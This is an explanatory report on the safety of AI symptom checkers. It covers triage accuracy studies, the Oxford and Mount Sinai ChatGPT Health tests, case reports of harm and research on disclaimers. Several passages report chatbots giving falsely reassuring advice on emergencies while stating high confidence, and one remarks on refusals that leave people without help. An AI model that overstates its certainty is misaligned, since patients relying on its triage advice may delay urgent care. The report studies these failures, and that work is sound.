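# Do human oversight, disclaimers and guardrails make AI symptom checkers safer?

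## What are AI symptom checkers, and how does a wrong suggestion cause harm?

A symptom checker is software that takes a person's symptoms and suggests possible conditions, a level of urgency, or both. The term covers purpose-built apps, questionnaires on hospital websites, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them this way. More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information, according to its maker, OpenAI, as reported by the public radio station KIOS in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). For safety, the most important part of the answer is usually the disposition, or recommended next step: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent care or the emergency department. A wrong disposition often carries no sign of doubt that would alert the user.

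Developers and health services use three kinds of safeguard with these tools. A disclaimer is a notice to the user that the tool is not a doctor, may be wrong, or does not replace professional advice. A guardrail is a technical restriction that blocks, changes or adds to the output. In clinician review, a health professional checks the output before or after it reaches the patient. Whether any of these prevents injuries depends on how an error leads to an injury, which depends partly on how the tool produces its answer.

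### From the first message to the disposition

The older type of symptom checker grew out of telephone advice lines, where nurses have long followed written protocols for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Naved and Luo (2024), in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, report that 95% of nurse call centres in the United States use one set of these, the Schmitt–Thompson protocols. Once software could ask the questions, patients could go through such protocols on their own.

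In *Sorting out symptoms*, Middleton, Butt and colleagues (2016) describe a tool of this kind built by their own company, babylon. The user picks a body part and answers roughly ten to twelve multiple-choice questions. Answers raise or lower a running score of "clinical worry". Some answers also add an outcome, such as going to hospital, to a list. These answers report red flags, which are symptoms or combinations of symptoms that call for urgent care until someone has excluded a dangerous cause. A seizure is one, and chest pain with shortness of breath is another. Other rules remove outcomes from the list, so that "rest at home" cannot stay on it when there is a red flag. The user sees the most urgent outcome that remains, and a clinician can trace it to the rule that produced it.

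Other questionnaires run on probabilities. In babylon's next system, which Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, tested for the company, a network links diseases to symptoms and risk factors. Epidemiological data show how common each disease is, and doctors estimate how often each disease produces each symptom. After every answer the software recalculates the probability of each disease, then picks the follow-up question that would do most to confirm or rule out the candidates. To choose among six dispositions, from self-care to an ambulance, it weighs the probability of each disease by the harm that disease would do under each disposition. It recommends the one with the lowest expected harm, after a penalty for excessive urgency. Red-flag rules sit on top and override the arithmetic. (Simpler designs exist: the program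 in *A light-weight symptom checker and its methodological validation* just asks about whichever symptom currently has the highest confidence value.)

The newer type of symptom checker is a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text that writes its answers by repeatedly predicting the next word. A plain LLM has no fixed questionnaire, explicit table of disease frequencies or list of red flags unless a developer adds them. It can give a disposition after a single message.

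Suppose a woman has had a severe headache for an hour. It began within seconds, and her neck is stiff. In a questionnaire, she answers questions about how the pain began and about her neck, which she had not thought to mention, and the two answers together trigger the advice "go to the emergency department". If she instead tells a chatbot that she has a bad headache and wants to know what to take, it may ask how the pain started, or it may immediately suggest painkillers, fluids and rest. KIOS reports a similar case from an Oxford experiment, in which two participants described the same scenario, involving a life-threatening condition, to an AI tool. One typed "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to the emergency room. The other left that phrase out and was told to take aspirin and stay home.

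Questionnaires cover only what their designers include. The 2018 Babylon system, for example, left out skin conditions, pregnancy and children.

### Measuring triage errors

Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means recommending more. Researchers usually measure the two with a pair of rates. If the only question is whether someone needs emergency care,

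sensitivity = emergencies sent to emergency care ÷ all emergencies

specificity = non-emergencies not sent there ÷ all non-emergencies

A symptom checker with low sensitivity under-triages many urgent cases, and one with low specificity over-triages many mild ones. Neither rate is very informative without the other. Middleton and colleagues mention a symptom checker that recommended emergency care whatever the user reported, which gives it perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Real designs often lean the same way, though less strongly. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* tested an app on walk-in emergency patients. Any "yes" to a high-urgency screening question moved the patient into the more urgent category, so the app missed few urgent cases but classified many mild ones as urgent.

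Suppose that 100,000 consultations with a symptom checker include 2,000 true emergencies. The tool sends 1,600 of those people to emergency care and tells the other 400 to wait, so its sensitivity is 80%. Its under-triage rate is 20% of emergencies but 0.4% of all consultations, so a developer and a critic could quote correct figures for the same tool that differ fifty-fold. Readers therefore need to check the denominator when comparing published rates, which range from 2% in one study in the review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* to 52% of emergency cases in a chatbot test that KIOS reports.

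### Why a chatbot sounds as sure when it is wrong

Many of those 400 people might ask someone else if the model sounded hesitant when it was wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the missing hesitation to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to reproduce the patterns in a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. But the form of a birthday sentence is easy to learn, so the model states a false date as fluently as a true one. The rare complications of an uncommon procedure are probably hard to learn for the same reason birthdays are.

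The second stage refines the model, but the way developers score it encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. With a 30% chance, for example, guessing earns an average of 0.3 points and abstaining earns zero. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would be better. Human feedback also encourages guessing, because the people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes.

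A model's internal probabilities contain some information about how reliable its answers are, but little of it reaches the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants read LLM explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer was rated more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 75–78% for the models' internal probabilities and 59–60% for the readers' estimates. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes and the models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to questions about symptoms.

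Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage is of limited help. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions. GPT-4o answered 78% correctly with an average stated confidence of 91%, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 50% correctly with an average of 99%. Warning GPT-4o that the information might be insufficient lowered its confidence by about one point. GPT-5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy, at 81% and 83% respectively. The researchers then replaced the correct answer with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, although its average confidence fell to 69%. This test is a little unfair, because the questions still contained all their original information and only the correct option was missing.

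*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) provides counterevidence. It tested a small model on 45 invented cases that pointed towards either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. The model's stated confidence was generally higher when it was right and lower when information was missing. The exception was a group of moderately Alzheimer-like cases with conflicting details, where it got four of nine trials right at an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are very few, but "equally sure" is still best read as a strong tendency with exceptions, and the tendency may be worst in mixed cases, where users would most need a warning. Users also read the chatbot's prose and seldom ask for a confidence percentage.

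### From error to injury

Engineers who work on medical devices define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, sets out. (Whether a given chatbot legally counts as a medical device is a separate matter.) For a symptom checker, the probability breaks down into three steps:

expected harm = chance the suggestion is wrong × chance the user follows it × chance nobody corrects it in time × severity

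Each chance applies only to the cases that reached that step. For example, the second factor is the share of people given a wrong suggestion who follow it, which may differ from the share who follow suggestions in general.

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who delayed seeking care after a reassuring answer from ChatGPT. A 63-year-old man began to see double a few days after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who had done the procedure called the symptoms harmless, but told him to contact a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they returned. When they did, the man already suspected a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation, so he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbances were possible after the procedure. The answer was that they were possible and usually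 temporary, and that he should inform his physician. He stayed home until a third episode about 24 hours later, when he called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. He went home after two days with no lasting deficit.

ChatGPT's answer was mostly true, but it failed to mention stroke. When the authors asked directly whether this could be a stroke, ChatGPT urged prompt medical care. The patient was reassured by the answer and did not act on its advice to see a doctor. Nobody corrected the mistake until his illness made it clear, and he was lucky that the harm was not severe. The paper's title blames ChatGPT for the delay, which seems a bit strong given that a doctor had reassured him first. A single case also can't show how often this happens.

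Each safeguard acts on a particular link:

- Guardrails act on the first. A rule that spots double vision after a heart procedure and forces emergency advice would have changed the answer itself.
- Disclaimers act on the second. They leave the suggestion as it is and try to make the user rely on it less. All eight tools in *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* carried one in their terms of use, which is not where a worried person looks.
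- Clinician review acts on the first link if it happens before the patient sees the output. If it happens afterwards, say when a nurse reads the log that evening and phones the patient, it acts on the third.

In the invented example, the tool tells 400 people with an emergency to wait. If 60% of them follow the advice, 240 people delay care. A guardrail that catches half of the 400 errors would reduce that number to 120. A disclaimer that lowers the share who follow the advice from 60% to 50% would reduce it to 200. If nurses instead reached a third of the 240 in time, 160 would remain. These figures don't show how many of the people who delay care would suffer lasting injury.

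The links are probably not independent, so multiplying average rates from separate studies could understate the harm. Unusual symptoms that mislead the software may well mislead the patient and the nurse too. A disclaimer also reaches the 1,600 people whom the tool rightly sends to hospital. If it lowers the share of users who follow the tool's advice by ten percentage points, whether that advice is right or wrong, 40 fewer people delay care after a wrong suggestion, but 160 more ignore a right one. A disclaimer can help only if it makes users doubt reassuring advice more than advice to seek care.

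### Harms on the other side

Making a tool more cautious can also cause harm, and because emergencies are rare, this can affect many more people than missed emergencies do. Suppose the invented symptom checker has a specificity of 90%. It would send 9,800 of the 98,000 people without an emergency to emergency care, about six for every real emergency it catches. Not all of them would go, but those who did would take up staff time. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* points out that this could indirectly harm other patients by leaving less care for them. *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* also mentions unnecessary referrals and treatment.

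Symptom checkers can also cause anxiety, which is harder to measure. Middleton and colleagues warn that a list of possible conditions can frighten people who have nothing serious if it includes a life-threatening one. They gave this as a reason for building a tool that recommended a next step without naming a disease. They were describing their own product, but the worry is reasonable, and it applies equally to a chatbot that adds a grave possibility to every answer as a precaution.

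A tool that refuses to answer can also leave people without help. A refusal contains no wrong suggestion, so it counts as error-free at the first link of the chain. But the person still has to decide what to do, perhaps at night and without a doctor they can reach or afford. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told the American broadcaster NPR, in a story republished by KIOS, that AI advice is "substantially better than nothing", a judgement he gave without any measurement. If the invented tool refused all 100,000 consultations, it would give none of the 400 false reassurances and none of the 1,600 correct warnings. Whether patients were better off would depend on how many of those 2,000 people would have gone to hospital unprompted.

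## How often are the suggestions wrong, and do users follow them?

For years, discussions of symptom checkers' accuracy relied on one audit, which Semigran and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2015. They ran 45 vignettes (invented patient cases) through 23 symptom checkers, including WebMD's, the Mayo Clinic's and one from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* reports that a third of the vignettes were emergencies, a third were less urgent and a third needed only self-care. The tools put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of 770 evaluations, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, while doctors whom the same team tested on 43 vignettes did so 72% of the time. The tools recommended the right level of urgency 57% of the time, and *Triage Accuracy of Symptom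 Checker Apps* describes them as rather risk-averse.

All 23 tools predate LLM chatbots, so these figures are now mostly of historical interest. Early chatbots were no safer in *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, which used data from 37 emergency department patients. It found under-triage rates of 14% for Ada, a symptom checker app, 19% for WebMD, 41% for ChatGPT 3.5 and 22% for ChatGPT 4.0. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but the rate nearly halved between the two ChatGPT versions, so a figure for a chatbot means little without the model's name and date. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of older research, adds no data on chatbots because all four of its studies tested rule-based tools.

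### People with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone

The user also affects how good the answer is. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured by how much in a randomised study run from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain), and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

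The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, chose a disposition and named the conditions behind their choice.

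When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models picked the right disposition 56% of the time on average. Participants who used the same models did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. The gap was much wider for naming at least one relevant condition:

| Model | Model alone, given the full scenario | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
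|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, so its success rate was somewhere between 40% and 50%.

The average success rate fell by 26 points when participants described the case in their own words, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. The two similar headache messages that received opposite advice, described earlier, also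 come from this trial.

The second loss is harder to explain. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. In participants' final answers, 39% of the conditions were relevant, so participants did little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but confidence is a poor guide because models sound confident almost regardless of whether they are right.

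These results make it harder to predict injuries from a model's error rate. Testing the model alone understates how often its suggestions are wrong in use, because users leave out information. Users also don't follow many of the correct suggestions, so trusting the tool too much isn't the only danger. All four groups, including the one without a chatbot, tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was.

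Tests with simulated patients and exam questions did not predict how real users would do. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while the people using it scored below 20%.

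The participants were not ill, and they received £2.25 each. The data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old, although developers can still build on Llama 3 because its weights are open. Better questions from a newer model might well reduce the first loss. The second loss depends on how people read and choose, so I expect it to shrink more slowly.

### The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health

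OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for consumers, on 7 January 2026. Within four days, a team at Mount Sinai in New York had collected 960 triage recommendations from it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) analysed them in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The product used gpt-5-mini at the time, and OpenAI may have changed the model since.

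The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They tested each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had commented on the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

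In half of the vignettes, three doctors had agreed on a single correct answer. The tool did well in the middle of the range, answering 93% of "within weeks" cases and 77% of "24–48 hours" cases correctly, but badly at both ends. It sent 65% of the stay-at-home cases to a doctor, though none to an emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* quotes Isaac Kohane, an outside commentator, calling LLMs "least safe at the clinical extremes".

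The 64 responses come from only four vignettes, though, covering two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone short of insulin). The tool under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in five of 32. Repeating each vignette 16 times shows how consistently the tool handles that patient, but very little about other emergencies. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the error rate from 52% to 17%, but neither figure estimates how often the tool misses real emergencies, because neither set is a sample of them.

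The asthma errors are still worrying. One of the tool's explanations described slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but treated it as less serious because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Comments from friends and family mattered only in the borderline vignettes, where the doctors had accepted two adjacent answers. There, adding a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" raised the share of recommendations that shifted from 3% to 13%. Press coverage made the tool sound easily talked out of an emergency, which goes too far. Only about half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range that the doctors accepted. (The study also found that the tool's suicide-crisis messages appeared erratically, which is a matter for the discussion of output restrictions.)

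OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that the tool is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the test required one recommendation from one prompt. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, generous to the tool, because real users describe their symptoms less completely. The Oxford transcripts support their claim about incomplete descriptions, but real users can also answer follow-up questions.

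Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They ran the 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and so on, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia. They changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both:

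| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, but the emergency rate triples. In every free-text error, the two LLM graders had placed the advice in the 24–48 hour category. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. The graders scored the main recommendation and ignored its conditions. In 60% of all free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the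 patient had not yet checked or reported.

This gives OpenAI's objection some force, since a one-message test treats the first reply as final advice. But it doesn't show that the tools are safe. Users get free-text replies, and a conditional plan protects only those who do the check it depends on. Someone who reads "get seen today" and books an afternoon appointment without testing their ketones may be in danger.

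The replication has weaknesses of its own. An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn it as a general claim. They had based it on 17 of their own cases. In one, about asthma, three models were right at most a quarter of the time when they had to pick a letter, but every time when they answered in free text. On the Mount Sinai cases, the effect was reversed. The right answer to the asthma case is also disputed. The one doctor who audited the answers did not accept that the patient clearly needed an emergency department, while Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay.

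The 52% is most safely taken to mean only that, in January 2026, ChatGPT Health usually told a patient with one kind of asthma attack to see a doctor within a day or two, advice that at least one doctor thinks was defensible. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbot triage, cites the figure too broadly, as a share of "clear emergency vignettes". It is a share of the responses to four of those vignettes.

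### Newer models and harder questions

Working out what might be wrong is a separate task from judging urgency. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, so some were obsolete when the study appeared in April. The models were given each case in stages, and at each stage they answered questions about possible conditions, tests, the final diagnosis or treatment.

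The models were weakest at differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. Their failure rates on this task were often above 80%, but one missing or extra condition was enough to fail a list, and the same models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle too early on a single answer. The scoring can't confirm this, because lists that were too short and lists that were too long both counted as failures. The weakness still matters for symptom checkers, because their users are nearly always at the early stage, with symptoms but no test results. The researchers switched off web search and optional reasoning modes, so consumer products may do better.

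*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* seems to cover the most recent models with published triage results, which it tested on respiratory questions. Under-triage occurred in 4.7% of 150 responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% from Grok 4.1. Among the 50 high-risk responses from each model, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. These rates are encouraging compared with the 41% for ChatGPT 3.5, although the cases and definitions differ. ChatGPT-5.5 made only four errors in 50 high-risk responses, so its true rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the flagship models released since the summer of 2026.

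Errors are no easier to spot when there are fewer of them. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 cases in which a chatbot under-triaged a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases and in 96% of all the ratings collected.

### Do people act on wrong advice?

The usual citation here is *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025). The researchers collected 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from an online health platform, then had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers sorted them into high and low accuracy. Three groups of about 100 people then read a selection of the answers.

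People in the first group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. The second group, who did not know the source, called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. They rated how likely they would be to follow the advice on a five-point scale, and the averages were 3.85 for low-accuracy AI answers, 4.00 for high-accuracy ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers. These differences in ratings were not statistically significant. The third group saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The label had little effect, except that people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when it credited a doctor.

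The physicians could rate an answer's accuracy as yes, maybe or no, and an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as "low accuracy". They also knew that an AI had written the answers, and the study found that physicians rated AI answers lower when they knew the source. Six other physicians who did not know the source saw no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the "low accuracy" advice may therefore have been reasonable to follow. Even so, lay readers barely distinguished better answers from worse ones. GPT-3 is long out of date, but that result is about readers, and newer models write more fluently.

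Neither this study nor the Oxford trial gives the figure needed here, the share of ill people who act on a wrong disposition. Research on real users comes closer. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker, in 2025. It recorded what users said they would do next, but not what they did. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom conversation to compare the accuracy of the suggested diagnoses.

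### Documented injuries

In the best-known injury, a 60-year-old man worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. For three months he replaced the salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. He then arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, claiming that his neighbour was poisoning him. Doctors diagnosed bromism, or chronic bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century and is now rare.

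Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk reported the case in a medical journal in August 2025. They could not verify what the man asked ChatGPT, which model answered or whether it warned him. OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*). The man's case shows that chatbot advice can contribute to a serious injury, but it isn't an example of failed triage because he had no symptoms when he asked. The case of the man with the transient ischaemic attack, who stayed home for a day after ChatGPT reassured him, is a better example.

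Case reports like these cannot give a rate. Doctors publish unusual cases, so a case of bromism is far more likely to be published than a case of appendicitis in which the patient came in a day late. Many patients never mention the chatbot, and doctors may not ask. Coverage can also make one injury look like several. The bromide case appears in two Live Science articles, in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* and in the AI Incident Database's *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), among others.

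The number of uses also makes it hard to infer the rate of harm from published cases. If 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health and one in a million comes to harm, that is 40 people harmed a day, or nearly 15,000 a year. A handful of published cases is compatible with that rate and with one ten times lower. Stories of patients who correctly diagnosed themselves with a chatbot are also common, but they don't show how often chatbots are right.

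### Compared with what?

If everyone follows the advice of the invented tool described earlier, 1,600 of the 2,000 people with an emergency go to hospital. If 1,700 would have gone without the tool, 100 fewer people get the care they need. If only 1,300 would have gone without it, 300 more do.

AI symptom checkers are usually compared with doctors, but for many users the alternative may be a web search, a guess, or an appointment next week. *CARE-Bench* cites a survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. It also cites an analysis of Microsoft Copilot conversations in which questions about personal symptoms rose in the evening. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Digital Health Insights, about 70% of health conversations happen outside normal clinic hours, and more than 580,000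 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital.

The Oxford trial is the best available evidence on how chatbots compare with a web search. Chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, and were worse at naming the relevant conditions. Chatbots compare better with older questionnaire-based symptom checkers. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency vignettes to the emergency department. The NHS 111 online symptom checker sent four, but recommended a call with a nurse for the fifth, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. A difference of one vignette is weak evidence, and the nurse might have caught the problem.

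The case that the tools help on balance is that people on their own underestimate urgency, as the Oxford control group did even with a search engine, while current models reliably recognise textbook emergencies. When the models err on mild cases, they mostly suggest an unnecessary appointment. They are also available at night and in places with few doctors. Even the 2024 models, working alone, chose the right level of care more often than people with a search engine did, so a design that gave users more of the model's information could do considerable good.

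This argument is reasonable, and may well be right for someone who would otherwise do nothing. Its weak point is the assumption that a good model leads to better decisions, because the Oxford participants lost most of the benefit at that step. The trial also doesn't show whether a chatbot is better than no advice, because its control group could search the web, and it didn't cover delayed appointments. A chatbot could save the life of a patient who would otherwise wait a week to see a doctor by telling them to "go today", or make the wait feel safe by telling them "this is usually temporary".

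## Do disclaimers change what users do?

Chatbot answers to health questions now seldom include a disclaimer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 LLMs 500 common health questions, three times each, and searched the answers for disclaimers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, included one in 26.3% of its answers. Four models from 2025 included one in 0.97% of theirs. But chatbots may still advise users to seek care. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a medical professional.

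### Disclaimers and referral advice

Both results can be true because the two studies counted different kinds of statement. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements that the model is not a medical professional or cannot give medical advice. They deliberately left out referral advice, such as a suggestion to consult a physician. Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referral advice on one five-step scale and scored each answer by the highest step it reached.

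| Most cautious wording in the answer | Sharma and colleagues | Reis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | No disclaimer | Step 1 |
| "I am not a doctor" | Disclaimer | Step 2 |
| See a doctor if it lasts or gets worse | No disclaimer | Step 3 |
| See a doctor | No disclaimer | Step 4 |
| Get medical help urgently | No disclaimer | Step 5 |

Both teams tested Grok 3. It gave no disclaimers in the first study and an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of its answers in the second.

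The questions also differed. Sharma and colleagues took theirs from popular web searches, and many were about drug interactions or test results. Reis and colleagues chose messages in which patients described undiagnosed symptoms and asked for help, to which a referral is a more natural reply. Their result is in line with a count of ten newer models in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which reports disclaimers in 83% of text answers about low back pain but only 28% of answers about images. The newer models may really warn more often than their predecessors, but a looser definition of "disclaimer" would produce the same rise.

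The fall that Sharma and colleagues found depends partly on which models they had for each year, because their yearly figures are plain averages. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash alone accounts for about 6.4 points of a 7.5% average. OpenAI's models make a cleaner series: 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. So the decline is real at one large company at least. (The paper also gives a 2025 average of 1.05% for questions about medical images. This doesn't match its own rates for each model, which average about 10% because Gemini 2.0 Flash still warned often.)

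Disclaimers were also scarce where a wrong answer could do the most damage. Across all models and years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about managing symptoms, but in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medication safety.

Nobody outside the companies knows why they dropped the disclaimers. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, who worked on the study of trust in GPT-3's medical answers described earlier. He suspects that companies are competing for users and that dropping the warning makes people worry less about false advice. A more innocent explanation is that developers thought better models needed fewer warnings. The more accurate models did include fewer warnings when interpreting medical images.

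Both teams queried the models through programming interfaces, so neither counted the fixed notices that apps show around the conversation, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." App users may therefore see a disclaimer of sorts next to every answer, even if no answer contains one.

Advice to see a doctor can itself be wrong, so the 97% does not show that the answers were safe. For example, ChatGPT Health told a patient with an asthma attack to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and that answer would have reached step 4. Reis and colleagues did not check whether the advice in their study was accurate, but some of it may not have been urgent enough. Their raters classed 40 of the 227 questions as highly urgent. GPT-4o reached step 5, advice to seek help urgently, in only 23 answers, two of them to questions of low urgency, so at least 19 of the 40 highly urgent questions got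 no such advice. Some of those patients could perhaps have waited a day, since the category covered "timely" as well as urgent visits.

### A test in which all the advice was harmful

The most direct experiment on medical disclaimers predates LLM chatbots. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, 2021) describes a spring 2020 experiment in which 32 people each read four questions about medicines aloud to simulated voice assistants, similar to Siri and Alexa. A researcher controlled the replies. In one question, the speaker has asthma and a nut allergy, takes a blood thinner, and wants something for a headache. The assistant suggested aspirin and related painkillers, which can cause serious bleeding in someone on that drug. All four replies came from real commercial assistants, and clinicians had judged each one harmful if acted on.

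Half of the replies ended with a spoken disclaimer that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". After each reply, participants said in their own words what they would do. Over the 128 trials, they said they would:

- follow the assistant's advice in 54 (42%)
- look for more information in 43 (34%)
- contact a doctor or other health professional in 23 (18%)
- do nothing in 8 (6%)

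The one-sentence disclaimer clearly affected the third choice, contacting a professional. Participants chose it in 19 of the 64 trials with a disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of the 64 without one (6%).

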